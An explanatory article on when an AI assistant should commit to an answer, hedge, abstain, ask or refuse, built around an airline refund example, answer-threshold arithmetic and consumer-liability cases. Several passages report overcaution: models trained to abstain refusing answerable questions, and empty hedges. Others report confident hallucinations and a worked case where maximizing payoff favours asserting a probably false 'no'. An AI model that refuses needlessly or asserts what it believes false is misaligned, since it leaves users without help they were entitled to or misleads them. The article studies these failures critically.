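# When an AI assistant should commit to an answer: weighing wrong answers, hedging and silence

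## The options open to an assistant that is unsure

Most current AI assistants run on a large language model, which developers first train to predict the next word in a very large body of text and then train further to be useful in conversation. Next-word prediction does not itself make the model stop when it lacks the relevant knowledge. When a user asks about something obscure, the model can still produce a fluent sentence with a wrong name or date, and a confident falsehood of this kind is usually called a hallucination. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three popular models what the acronym PGGB stands for. One replied with a statistical method, another with an investment fund and the third with "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none said it didn't know or asked where the user had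 seen the acronym.

An assistant that is unsure can answer outright, qualify its answer, say that it doesn't know, ask the user a question, look up the answer, or decline. People who use a model as an adviser often act on its reply without checking another source, so a wrong answer can lose them money or harm their health, and a useless one can leave them without help they needed. A model that works as an agent, making bookings or payments by itself, acts directly on its guesses, and some of those actions can't be undone.

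### A question about a refund

A customer asks a travel company's chat assistant whether a ticket is refundable. The assistant can see that it is an economy ticket, but the booking summary does not show whether it is Flex, which is refundable, or Basic, which is not. If 80 of every 100 economy tickets are Flex, "yes" is probably correct but has a 20% chance of being wrong. The assistant has at least seven possible replies.

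| Reply | Kind of reply | Where it leaves the customer |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes, your ticket is refundable." | Commitment | Free to cancel, and out of pocket if the ticket is Basic |
| "Probably, but check your booking." | Hedge | With a likely answer and a reason to check it |
| "It depends on many factors." | Empty hedge | Where they started |
| "I don't know." | Abstention | Aware that they must ask elsewhere |
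| "Does your confirmation say Flex or Basic?" | Question back | One step from an answer, if they can find the confirmation |
| The assistant opens the fare record, then answers | Look-up | With a better answer, a little later |
| "I'm not allowed to discuss refunds. Please call the refund desk." | Refusal | Aware of a rule, and of who can help |

A confident wrong answer can cost a company money, as a Canadian case shows. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that he could claim the reduction after travelling, as long as he applied within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Another page on the site stated that the reduction could not be claimed after travel. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for two tickets and applied for the reduction, but Air Canada refused. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*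 (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, including the chatbot's answers, and awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages.

The chatbot's reply linked to the page with the correct rule, but this did not help the airline. The reply gave Moffatt no reason to doubt it, and the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. Air Canada had to pay for the error, but the case doesn't show whether the software could have estimated its own reliability, because the airline offered no information about how the chatbot worked.

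### Committing, hedging, abstaining and refusing

An assistant commits when it gives one definite answer that can turn out right or wrong. If a user asks whether a ticket is refundable, "Yes" and "No" are both commitments, because the fare record can prove either one false.

A hedge is an answer that carries a marker of doubt, such as "probably", or is less specific than what the user asked for. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, gives an example of the less specific kind (OpenAI, 2025). When a user asks how many species of large animals died out in the last ice age, "over 100" and "100-150" are acceptable replies, but "127" is a violation because the assistant has no basis for that precision.

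"It depends on many factors" sounds like a hedge but tells the user almost nothing. A reader can't tell this from the wording alone. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026), a study of how models engage with people who disagree with them, includes a scoring guide that lists "it depends" as a hedge, along with "I think" and "might", but gives no credit for filler that puts no real limit on certainty. That guide measures how open a speaker seems to other views. A reply to a customer asking whether a ticket is refundable needs to pass a harder test, which is whether it should change what the customer believes or does. "It depends on many factors" fails that test because the customer already knew that some tickets are refundable and others are not.

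OpenAI applies something close to this harder test to a question about why one company wants to buy another. In the acceptable reply, the assistant relays what press reports suggest and adds that neither company has confirmed it. In the unacceptable one, it says little more than that the reason is hard to know and everything is speculation. Both replies admit doubt, but the second leaves out the available information.

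An assistant abstains when it declines to answer because it does not know the answer well enough, and refuses when it declines because of a rule or a feared harm, whatever it knows. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*. They use "epistemic abstention" for cases where the model lacks a sufficient basis for a reliable answer, perhaps because evidence is missing or the question rests on a false premise. In a safety refusal, the model turns down a harmful or disallowed request that it may be able to fulfil.

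An assistant that declines because of a company's rule about refunds is refusing, since it lacks permission to answer. Anthropic gives a similar example in its constitution for Claude, a published statement of the character and conduct it wants from its Claude models. An airline instructs its customer-service assistant not to discuss the weather. A new employee given that instruction would probably guess that the airline wants to avoid seeming to give authoritative advice about delays, and would tell customers that the subject is off limits. The assistant should do the same, even if it has a perfect forecast.

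The two kinds of declining can sound alike, but the customer's next step is different. A customer who hears "I don't know" can sensibly check the booking confirmation, while one who is refused needs a person with the authority to discuss refunds. Anthropic wants Claude always to be willing to tell users what it cannot help with, even when it cannot say why, so that they can look for help elsewhere. Refusals also tend to sound certain. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) classifies the wording of refusals by 16 models and found no hedging from any model. If an assistant says "I can't help with that" when it simply doesn't know the answer, the customer may wrongly think a rule prevents it from answering.

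Much of the research literature uses "abstention" more broadly. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), defines it as any refusal to answer, including expressions of uncertainty and refusals over potential harm. It classes "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be..." as partial abstention. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) defines abstention as holding back a definitive answer when the model cannot reliably resolve the query, which would include many hedges. Two papers that both report an abstention rate may therefore have counted different replies. The broad sense suits a survey, but the narrow one is better for working out when to answer, because it separates abstention from hedges and from refusals over harm. A hedge gives the user information that silence does not, and learning more can let an assistant answer a question it had abstained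 on but does not remove its reason for refusing a harmful request.

An assistant can postpone the choice by looking something up or asking the user a question. OpenAI wants its models to try context and trusted sources such as files or web search first, and to ask the user only if they are still uncertain. Even then, a question is not always worth the user's time. If a user asks for popular colleges in Rochester, the assistant should list the ones in New York and note that there are other Rochesters. But if a user asks for the roster of "the Giants", it should ask which of three teams they mean, unless earlier conversation shows which one they follow. Asking is more worthwhile when a wrong assumption would do more harm, as in OpenAI's examples of a financial transaction and a text for a user's spouse that goes to an ex.

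For the refund, the assistant should first check the fare record, then ask the customer whether the fare is Flex or Basic. The record may be out of date, or the customer may misread the confirmation, so the assistant must still decide whether to commit to an answer, though with better odds of being right than before.

### Confidence and calibration

Confidence is the estimated probability that the assistant's answer is correct. If 80 of every 100 tickets are Flex, an assistant that knows nothing else about the booking should have 80% confidence in "yes" and 20% in "no".

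Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct at that confidence. Of 100 answers given at 80% confidence, 80 should be right. If only 60 are right, the assistant is overconfident, and if 95 are right, it is underconfident. A single reply cannot show whether an assistant is well calibrated. If a customer hears "80% likely" and then finds a Basic ticket, the assistant may still be well calibrated, because such answers should be wrong for 20 customers in every 100.

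Kalai and colleagues explain the idea with a weather forecaster who gives a probability of rain each day. A minimal requirement is that the average forecast match the share of days on which it rains. A stricter one is that the two match at every level, so that it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. The stricter requirement matters to anyone who relies on a particular answer. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 100 at 50%, and gets 70 right in each group. Its average confidence and overall accuracy are both 70%, so it meets the minimal requirement. But a customer who trusts one of the 90% answers faces a 30% chance of error instead of the 10% they were led to expect.

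An assistant can be well calibrated without knowing much. If it tells every economy customer "80% likely" and that is the true rate across those customers, it is perfectly calibrated, but it needs the fare record to distinguish one ticket from another.

Users seldom see confidence stated as a number. OpenAI tells its models to avoid percentages unless the user or developer asks for them, and to use everyday phrases instead, such as "I don't know" when the model has no leading guess, and "I think" or "it might be" when it has one with a decent chance of being wrong. Anthropic's definition of calibration covers confidence expressed in words, and it asks Claude to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. Such wording is harder to check than a percentage because the reader has to convert "I think" into odds.

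### Wrong answers, empty hedges and needless silence

An unsure assistant can fail its user in three main ways. It can give a wrong answer without showing doubt, offer a hedge that tells the user nothing, or decline to answer when it was confident enough for an answer to be worthwhile.

OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. (The ranking is from the October 2025 version; OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record a further revision in August 2026.) The ranking is incomplete as a guide to conduct because the assistant must choose before it knows the outcome. A plain "yes" about the refund could turn out to be the best outcome or the worst, while silence ranks in between. To decide whether to answer, the assistant also needs to know how confident it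 is and roughly how much worse a wrong answer would be than none. The ranking also omits the empty hedge, which is neither right nor wrong.

Anthropic does not accept vagueness as a safe option, though that gap could make it look like one. It calls deliberately vague or noncommittal answers meant to avoid controversy or placate people "epistemic cowardice", and treats them as a breach of honesty. It also instructs Claude never to see an unhelpful response as automatically safe. The word "deliberately" matters because an assistant that has no idea about the fare and one that is avoiding blame might both reply "It depends on many factors".

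Reducing one of these failures can easily increase another. If the travel assistant says "yes" to 100 economy customers, 80 get a right answer and 20 get a wrong one. A developer could remove the 20 errors by having the assistant say "I don't know" to everyone, but that would also remove the 80 right answers. Saying "It depends on many factors" has the same effect, though it seems more helpful. Kalai and colleagues found that when a test penalizes errors heavily, a model that never answers can even outscore models that answer too readily.

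Real models show the same trade in a milder form. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| Model | No specific answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% |
| o4-mini (older) | 1% | 24% | 75% |

The newer model declined to answer far more often, and nearly all of those extra abstentions replaced wrong answers. Its error rate was 49 percentage points lower, while its rate of right answers fell by only two points. Judging by these figures, the older model was guessing very often. But the models also differ in other ways, so the table can't isolate the effect of caution.

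Kalai and colleagues ran an experiment on the same test. They had a model answer each question twice, asked it whether the two answers agreed, and recorded an abstention if they did not. With this check, the share of right answers from Google's Gemini 3 Pro fell from 71% to 61%. Judging by the published scores, its wrong answers fell from about 28% to 9%, so the check removed roughly two errors for each right answer lost. Some of the lost right answers were presumably lucky guesses that a careful assistant should have withheld anyway, so the ten-point drop overstates how often the model abstained needlessly. A scoreboard that counts only right answers would still record the change as a loss, which is one reason tests reward guessing.

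Training can also make models too cautious. Wen and colleagues report that fine-tuning models on examples of appropriate abstention makes them better at abstaining, but that several teams also saw them refuse more questions they should have answered. Developers also try to make models less cautious. In March 2026 OpenAI announced an update to its GPT-5.3 Instant model meant to cut "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing" and make answers more accurate. The announcement has no figures for right answers, wrong answers or abstentions, so users could not tell from it whether the model had dropped only unnecessary caveats.

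## The confidence at which answering pays

The travel assistant is 80% confident that the customer's economy ticket is refundable. Whether that is enough for a plain "yes" depends on what a right answer is worth to the customer, how much harm a wrong one does, and what the customer loses if the assistant abstains. Given numbers for these, we can calculate the answer threshold, the confidence above which answering has a higher expected value than abstaining.

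### Deriving the threshold

Suppose a right answer gains the customer G, a wrong answer costs L, and silence costs S. Let p be the assistant's confidence in its best answer. If the assistant answers, the customer gains G with probability p and loses L with probability 1 − p, so the expected payoff is

pG − (1 − p)L

Silence has a payoff of −S whatever the truth is. Answering is better when pG − (1 − p)L > −S, which rearranges to

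p > (L − S) / (G + L)

The right-hand side is the threshold, t. It rises as wrong answers do more harm, and falls as right answers become more valuable or silence does more harm. If silence does more harm than a wrong answer, t is negative and the assistant should always answer.

If a right answer earns 1 (G = 1) and an abstention earns 0 (S = 0), the formula reduces to t = L/(1 + L), where L is the penalty for a wrong answer.

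| Wrong-answer penalty L | Threshold t | Score for 100 answers given exactly at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 50 − 50 × 1 = 0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 75 − 25 × 3 = 0 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 90 − 10 × 9 = 0 |

At the threshold, the expected gain from answering equals the expected penalty, so answering does no better than silence. The threshold rises with the penalty for a wrong answer, and reaches 99% only when a wrong answer does 99 times as much harm as a right one does good. If a test doesn't penalize wrong answers, the threshold is zero and any guess is worth making.

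In the refund case, a right answer might be worth 1 to the customer. A wrong one might be worth −4, because the customer may cancel a Basic ticket and lose the fare, and silence −0.5, because the customer has to find out some other way. These figures are illustrative, and the airline might choose different ones. With the customer's figures, the threshold is (4 − 0.5)/(1 + 4) = 0.70, so at 80% confidence the assistant should say "yes". The expected payoff is then 0.8 − 0.2 × 4 = 0, which is better than the −0.5 for silence.

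The cost of silence, S, should not include the value of the right answer the customer could have had, because G already counts that benefit. Counting it twice would raise S from 0.5 to 1.5 and lower the threshold from 0.70 to 0.50. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) found a similar mistake in a published dataset on bank loans. Its cost table charged the bank 1 for turning away a good customer and nothing for turning away a bad one, although the bank's cash is the same in both cases. Elkan recommends measuring every payoff from the same baseline, the position before the decision.

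The rule comes from work on machines that read printed text. Worn type and other noise can make a character hard to identify, so a machine may be allowed to reject it instead of guessing. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, derived the best policy for such a machine by minimizing expected risk, with a weight for the consequences of each decision. Most later work cites the version in Chow's 1970 paper, where the penalty is 1 for an error, 0 for a right answer and c for a rejection. The machine should answer when its chance of error is below c, which is the same as its chance of being right, p, satisfying p > 1 − c.

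This is the same rule in different units. Chow's c is the difference in value between a right answer and silence, divided by the difference between a right answer and a wrong one, or (G + S)/(G + L). In the refund example, c is 1.5/5 = 0.3, so the threshold is again 1 − 0.3 = 0.70.

On a yes-or-no question, Chow's rule has the assistant say "yes" if its confidence in "yes" is above 1 − c, say "no" if it is below c, and abstain otherwise. If c is 0.5 or more, the assistant never abstains, because one of the two answers has at least a 50% chance of being right. The assistant doesn't need an exact probability. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, when c is 0.2 it makes no difference whether the confidence is 88% or 96%, since both are above 80%. But an error that puts the estimate on the wrong side of the threshold does matter. If the assistant's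 "80%" is really 60%, it will answer the refund question when it should have abstained. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each possible answer.

### When a wrong "yes" costs more than a wrong "no"

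The refund calculation used one penalty for all wrong answers, but the two errors have different consequences. A customer wrongly told "yes" may cancel and lose the fare, while one wrongly told "no" may only keep a ticket they would rather have returned, or call the refund desk to argue. Suppose the penalty for a wrong "yes" is still 4 but the penalty for a wrong "no" is 0.5, and the assistant is now only 65% confident that the ticket is refundable.

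| Reply | If refundable (65%) | If not refundable (35%) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | +1 | −4 | −0.75 |
| "No" | −0.5 | +1 | +0.025 |
| Silence | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

"No" has the best expected payoff, although the assistant thinks it is probably false. With these payoffs, silence can never beat "no", because a wrong "no" loses 0.5, the same as silence, and a right one gains 1. An assistant that only maximized payoff would therefore never abstain, and would answer "no" whenever its confidence that the ticket was refundable was below about 77%.

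This arithmetic is sound when the choice is an action. Elkan observes that it can be best to act as if one possibility is true even when another is more probable. Elkan's example is a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment, which it can decline without asserting that the customer is a thief. With Elkan's illustrative figures, the bank should decline a $1,000 payment once the chance of fraud passes about 4%, even though the payment is then 96% likely to be legitimate.

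The assistant's "no", by contrast, is an assertion, and customers will assume it reflects what the assistant knows about their ticket. Yet 65 of every 100 customers who got this "no" would have a refundable ticket. The payoffs in the table also hold only if customers believe the reply, and they would stop relying on it if they learned that "no" often meant "probably yes, but a mistake would be expensive". The "no" would also hide the 65% chance of a refund from customers who have to cancel anyway and would lose nothing by applying.

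It is safer to apply honesty first, as a limit on the options, than to add a penalty for dishonesty to the table. With a penalty, the false answer would again come out best if one error were enough worse than the other. With a limit, the assistant rules out any answer it believes to be false, then picks the remaining option with the best payoff. At 65% confidence in "yes", the remaining options are "yes" at −0.75 and silence at −0.5, so it should abstain. With these payoffs, a sincere assistant says "yes" above 70% and withholds a plain answer between 50% and 70%. Below 50% it can say "no", but a bare "no" from an assistant that is only 51% sure sounds too certain, so sincerity probably requires more confidence than that.

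The assistant can still pass on the caution that made "no" seem attractive. It can say "It's probably refundable, but don't cancel until you've checked the fare," to advise the customer to act as if the ticket might be Basic without claiming that it is.

### Asking or checking first

Looking up the fare or asking the customer has a cost too, in time and effort. Call it k. If the check always reveals the truth, the assistant can then give a right answer, for a payoff of G − k. This beats silence when k < G + S. It beats answering at once when

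k < (1 − p)(G + L)

because the check turns each would-be error into a right answer, an improvement of G + L, and a share 1 − p of the answers would have been errors. In the refund case at 80% confidence, checking beats silence if it costs less than 1.5, and beats a plain "yes" if it costs less than 0.2 × 5 = 1. Opening a fare record should cost far less than that.

The assistant therefore needs more confidence to answer outright when checking is easy. If k is 0.25, it should answer without checking only above 95% confidence, although 70% was enough when its only alternative was silence.

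Checks are sometimes wrong in practice. Suppose the assistant asks whether the confirmation says Flex or Basic, and one customer in ten misreads it. Out of 100 customers, 80 have Flex tickets. Of these customers, 72 say Flex and get a correct "yes", while 8 say Basic and get a wrong "no". Of the 20 with Basic tickets, 18 get a correct "no" and 2 get a wrong "yes". If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong "yes" loses 4 and a wrong "no" loses 0.5, the total is 72 + 18 − 8 − 4 = 78, or 0.78 per customer. Answering "yes" to everyone would have scored 0, so the question is worth asking if asking it lowers the score by less than 0.78 per customer. A perfect check would have been worth 1.

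Decision theorists call this quantity the value of information, which is the expected payoff of the best decision after hearing the answer minus the payoff of the best decision now. A question that has no bearing on the decision has no such value. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) makes this point about questions whose answers change neither the assistant's beliefs nor the value of its actions. Asking the refund customer whether they prefer a window seat would be one such question. Even a relevant question has no value if no reply would change the decision. Suppose the assistant is already 99% sure the ticket is Flex, and one customer in ten misreads the confirmation. A reply of "Basic" would lower its confidence only to about 92%, and it would still say "yes", so it may as well not ask.

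Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had language models make this calculation during a task. The model estimates how likely each possible user intention is, simulates the replies to a candidate question, and asks it only if the expected gain exceeds the penalty for asking. They compared this with simpler methods, including one that keeps asking until the model's stated confidence passes a hand-tuned threshold. Across guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping, the calculation matched or beat the best hand-tuned method in 18 of 20 conditions. One test mixed animal guessing, where success was worth 1, with diagnosis, where it was worth 10. With a low penalty per question, the new method scored 14.14, compared with 11.49 for the best confidence threshold. Under a single threshold, the model needs the same confidence to guess an animal as to make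 a diagnosis, so it is likely to ask too much about one or too little about the other.

If the user can easily correct a wrong answer, the assistant may do better to answer first. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that compares the value of asking with the value of acting and then hearing a correction. Once corrections were possible, it asked less on ambiguous questions and needed fewer questions and corrections in total, while the other methods tested needed more. In a household planning task, it asked about a fifth as many questions as a model fine-tuned to ask, and satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences, compared with 44% for that model. A language model played the user in the question-answering test, so the test did not measure real people's patience. Giving an ordinary reasoning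 model more time to think did not have the same effect. Above a low setting, it asked very few clarifying questions and its answers did not consistently improve. In the refund example, a correction would come too late if the customer had already cancelled.

People seem to weigh similar things when deciding whether to answer or ask first. In *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026), 125 people chose replies to questions such as a bar customer's "What drinks do you have?" If the list of options was long, participants asked more often when they were unsure what the customer wanted. If it was short, uncertainty made no clear difference to how often they asked, but unsure participants more often listed everything. In a second experiment, participants rated how likely they were to ask before following an instruction, such as fetching a pot from one of several cabinets. Uncertainty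 about what to do raised the rating by about 20 points out of 100, while making a mistake more serious raised it by only 4 or 5.

When an assistant can ask a question, it may need two confidence thresholds instead of one. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) derives them for household and factory robots that can carry out an instruction, ask about it, or refuse it. It assigns a penalty of 20 for carrying out an unsafe instruction, 4 for refusing a clear one, and, for asking, 1 if the instruction was clear and 2 if it was unsafe. A robot deciding whether an instruction is clear or unsafe should carry it out if it is more than about 95% confident that the instruction is clear, refuse if it is less than 40% confident, and ask in between. If the only risk is that the task is impossible, the thresholds fall to 67% and 25%, because the penalty for trying an impossible task is 3. On household instructions, this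 method had an average penalty of 0.28 per instruction, against 0.57 to 0.83 for the alternatives, and it carried out none of the 142 unsafe test instructions.

Derner also found that such a rule can fail when it estimates confidence only by asking the model ten times and counting votes. With two of the six model set-ups, this version never carried out a clear instruction. If even a unanimous vote corresponds to less confidence than the threshold, no instruction can qualify.

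### When the costs have no common price

Sometimes an operator can't say how much worse a wrong answer is than an abstention. A clinic, for example, may not know how many minutes of a doctor's time are worth spending to avoid one wrong diagnosis. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) compares Chow's approach, which requires a number for this trade-off, with two models that don't. In the bounded-improvement model, the operator sets a maximum selective risk (the share of answered questions that are answered wrongly), and the assistant answers as many questions as it can within that limit. In the bounded-abstention model, the operator sets a minimum coverage (the share of questions that are answered), and the assistant minimizes its selective risk while meeting it.

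Suppose the travel assistant gets 100 questions. It is 95% confident in its answers to 40 of them, 80% in 30 and 60% in the other 30, and it is well calibrated.

| Model | What the operator sets | Questions answered | Expected wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-based | Costs that give t = 0.70 | All at 95% and 80% (70 in total) | 8 (11% of answers) |
| Bounded-improvement | Selective risk of at most 8% | All at 95%, and 10 of the 30 at 80% (50 in total) | 4 (8% of answers) |
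| Bounded-abstention | Coverage of at least 85% | All at 95% and 80%, and 15 of the 30 at 60% (85 in total) | 14 (16% of answers) |

Franc and colleagues proved that all three models lead to the same kind of strategy. The assistant prepares the answer with the lowest expected loss, gives it if the risk is below some threshold, and abstains if the risk is above it. For questions exactly at the threshold, the assistant may need to choose at random whether to answer, which is how 10 of the 30 questions at 80% get an answer in the table. The models share this strategy because an assistant that answered a question at 60% and skipped one at 80% could swap them, answer just as many questions and expect fewer errors. So the assistant always does best by starting with the questions it is surest about, and the models differ only in where it stops.

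A limit on selective risk applies to the average risk across answers, which customers could easily misunderstand. Under the 8% limit, ten customers get answers that each have a 20% chance of being wrong, because the safer answers bring the average down. The limit also makes the treatment of one question depend on the others. If the assistant got 80 questions at 95% confidence instead of 40, it could answer 20 of the 30 at 80% and still meet the limit, even though those 30 would be no easier. With fixed penalties, the extra easy questions would not change its decision about them.

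Setting a target still implies a weight for errors. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) describes a result from Chow's 1970 paper that as a system rejects more, its error rate falls at a rate equal to the rejection threshold, so each further rejection removes less error than the last. At the 8% limit in the example, the borderline questions have 80% confidence. Abstaining on ten more of them would remove about two errors and eight right answers. An operator who is content to stop there treats one error as about as bad as four right answers are good, which means L = 4 if silence carries no penalty. The 85% coverage target has its borderline at 60%, which implies L = 1.5. An operator who finds the implied L absurd has a good reason to change the target.

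The targets are easier to apply in practice because the assistant only needs a score that ranks its answers from safest to riskiest. The operator can then set the cutoff using past questions with known answers. With explicit penalties, the assistant also needs to know which answers have a probability above t of being correct.

### Ignorance and chance

All of these rules treat a 20% chance of error the same way, whatever causes it, but the cause might matter. For example, an assistant might know from long experience that 80% of one airline's economy tickets are Flex. Another airline might sell only one kind of economy ticket, which the assistant is 80% sure is Flex. If the assistant can't see the fare record, it has 80% confidence in "yes" for a customer of either airline. Learning more about the first airline's ticket sales would not improve its answers, but finding out whether the second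 airline's ticket is Flex would settle the question for all of that airline's economy customers.

Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, propose abstaining only because of the kind of doubt that the second airline creates. They compare the assistant's expected loss with that of an ideal predictor, which knows the true probabilities but still can't foresee the outcome of chance. The difference is the expected regret, and the assistant abstains when it exceeds a set cost. Total uncertainty is then the sum of two parts, which the literature calls aleatoric uncertainty (chance) and epistemic uncertainty (ignorance):

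total = chance + ignorance

When each error counts as 1, the total is the assistant's probability of error, and ignorance is the ideal predictor's expected accuracy minus the assistant's. For the first airline, the ideal predictor would also be right 80% of the time, so ignorance is 0 and chance is 0.20. For the second, it would be right every time, so ignorance is 0.20 and chance is 0. If the penalty for abstaining is 0.1, the assistant would answer customers of the first airline and abstain for customers of the second.

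Ignorance in this sense counts only if removing it could change the answer. Suppose a third airline's economy tickets are either all Flex or 60% Flex, and the assistant thinks each is equally likely. Its confidence in "yes" is again 80%, but "yes" is the best answer in both cases, so the expected regret is zero. Tsvilodub and colleagues note that expected regret equals the expected value of perfect information, which is zero when the information can't change the answer. The division between ignorance and chance also depends on what the assistant can see. If it could open the fare record, the 20% that counted as chance for the first airline would count as ignorance, because the assistant could look up the ticket type.

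A customer deciding whether to cancel has little reason to care whether an error came from chance or from ignorance, because a Basic ticket costs them the fare either way. The threshold for answering them should therefore use the total risk of error. Regret is the better guide when abstaining means passing the question to someone who knows more. For the first airline, a colleague who knew the exact ticket mix but couldn't see the booking would be wrong just as often as the assistant, so a referral would waste time. For the second, the same colleague would remove the whole 20% risk. The assistant should refer the question when the referral costs less than the errors it prevents, which is the rule of abstaining when regret exceeds a cost.

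The evidence for regret-based abstention is still limited. Franc and Paplham tested it on simulated data, fitting curves to noisy points whose true source they knew. It had the lowest regret at every training set size, as one would expect from a method designed to minimize regret. When training data was scarce, it behaved almost identically to a method using total uncertainty, because most of the uncertainty was ignorance.

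Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, extend the idea to an operator who wants to limit both errors and regret. They prove that the best rule is to abstain when a weighted sum of chance and ignorance is too high, with ignorance weighted at least as heavily as chance. Equal weights give the ordinary rule based on total risk, and putting all the weight on ignorance gives the regret rule. They also compare fourteen ways of estimating uncertainty on images that many people had labelled, using the spread of those labels as a reference for how ambiguous each image was. Some methods that ranked near the top on one measure ranked near the bottom on another, so a developer deciding when to refer a question can't rely on a method just because it did best at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

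## Whose costs should set the threshold

The 70% threshold for the refund question came from the customer's payoffs. The airline is the deployer, the company that puts the assistant in front of users, and its payoffs are different. A right answer might save it a few minutes of staff time, worth 0.2. Silence might cost it only 0.1, since most customers will look elsewhere on its website. A wrong "yes" might cost it 9, because it may have to compensate the customer, handle the complaint and do without their next booking. With these illustrative figures, the airline's threshold is

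t = (9 − 0.1) / (0.2 + 9) ≈ 0.97

At 80% confidence, the customer does better with an answer and the airline with silence.

| | Plain "yes" | Silence | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0 | −0.5 | 70% |
| Airline | 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 9 = −1.64 | −0.1 | 97% |

The customer and the airline disagree about whether the assistant should answer whenever its confidence is between 70% and 97%. Both already accept that the chance of a refund is 80%, so better calibration would not help. Looking up the fare record would resolve the disagreement, because it would give the customer a right answer and spare the airline an expensive error. The conflict is serious only for questions that nobody can easily check.

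### Who pays for a wrong answer

Part of the airline's cost of 9 may be compensation it pays the customer. Suppose a wrong "yes" costs the customer 4 and costs the airline 5 in complaints and lost business. A tribunal may then order the airline to reimburse the customer's 4, which brings the airline's total to 9. If a unit is the same amount of money for both, the thresholds are as follows.

| | Customer | Airline | Both together |
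|---|---|---|---|
| No compensation | 70% | 94% | 82% |
| Full compensation | Any answer beats silence | 97% | 82% |

Compensation moves the customer's and the airline's thresholds further apart. A customer who will get the money back has nothing to lose from a guess, while the airline has more to lose. The combined threshold stays at 82% because the payment only moves 4 units from one party to the other. Adding the customer's original 4 to the airline's 9 would count that payment twice and give 87%. At 80% confidence, silence is slightly better for the two together (−0.6) than a plain "yes" (−0.84).

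Real compensation is slower and less certain than this. Moffatt first asked Air Canada for the reduced fare on November 17, 2022, and the Civil Resolution Tribunal did not decide the case until February 14, 2024. The airline had offered a $200 coupon. With interest and tribunal fees, it ended up owing C$812.02, which covered the overpaid fare but not the time Moffatt spent on the claim.

A company is also not automatically liable for every error. To prove negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show, among other things, that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate and that he had reasonably relied on it. A reply telling him to confirm the rule with an agent would presumably have weakened his claim, but the tribunal had no such reply to consider. It rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was in effect a separate legal entity, responsible for its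 own actions.

The size of such awards matters less to a deployer than how often customers claim them. Suppose a right answer saves an airline $5 in staff time and silence costs it nothing. If every wrong answer led to an $812 award, the airline should want the assistant to answer only when it is more than 99.4% confident. If only one misled customer in a hundred claimed, a wrong answer would cost the airline $8.12 on average, and its threshold would fall to 62%. That is below the customer's 70%, so a deployer's threshold can also be too low for the customer. Customers wrongly told that they can't get a refund are even less likely to claim, because those who believe the answer never apply, and the airline keeps the money.

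Courts and regulators have since made it harder for companies to disown what their assistants tell people. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (CMA, 2026), guidance from Britain's competition regulator, says businesses are responsible if an AI agent they use does something illegal. *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026), a consultant's commentary, describes a ruling of June 9, 2026 in which the Regional Court of Munich held Google liable for its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. The summaries had linked two publishers to scams, though none of the cited sources did. The court rejected Google's argument that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources.

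The Munich case also involved a third party, the publishers, who neither asked the question nor ran the software but were the subject of the false answer. A threshold that balances only harm to the user against harm to the deployer would leave out harm to the publishers.

### Who pays for silence

Deployers can usually leave the burden of silence to the user, who has to search or wait on the phone. A new California rule shifts some of that burden back to deployers. According to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026), from January 1, 2027 businesses must try to connect a customer who is stuck with a chatbot to a person within 15 minutes, or call back. In the refund example, the airline's threshold would fall from 97% to the customer's 70% if each abstention cost the airline about 2.6 instead of 0.1. Few handoffs would cost that much, but the rule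 moves the airline's threshold toward the customer's without reducing the cost of errors.

In medicine, silence can do serious harm. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) uses 100 test cases based on questions that primary-care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. For each case, three physicians rated the possible actions from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or more counted as a harm of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or less counted as a harm of commission. The current edition covers 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical references. Their advice had the potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. A policy of doing nothing had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any of the models.

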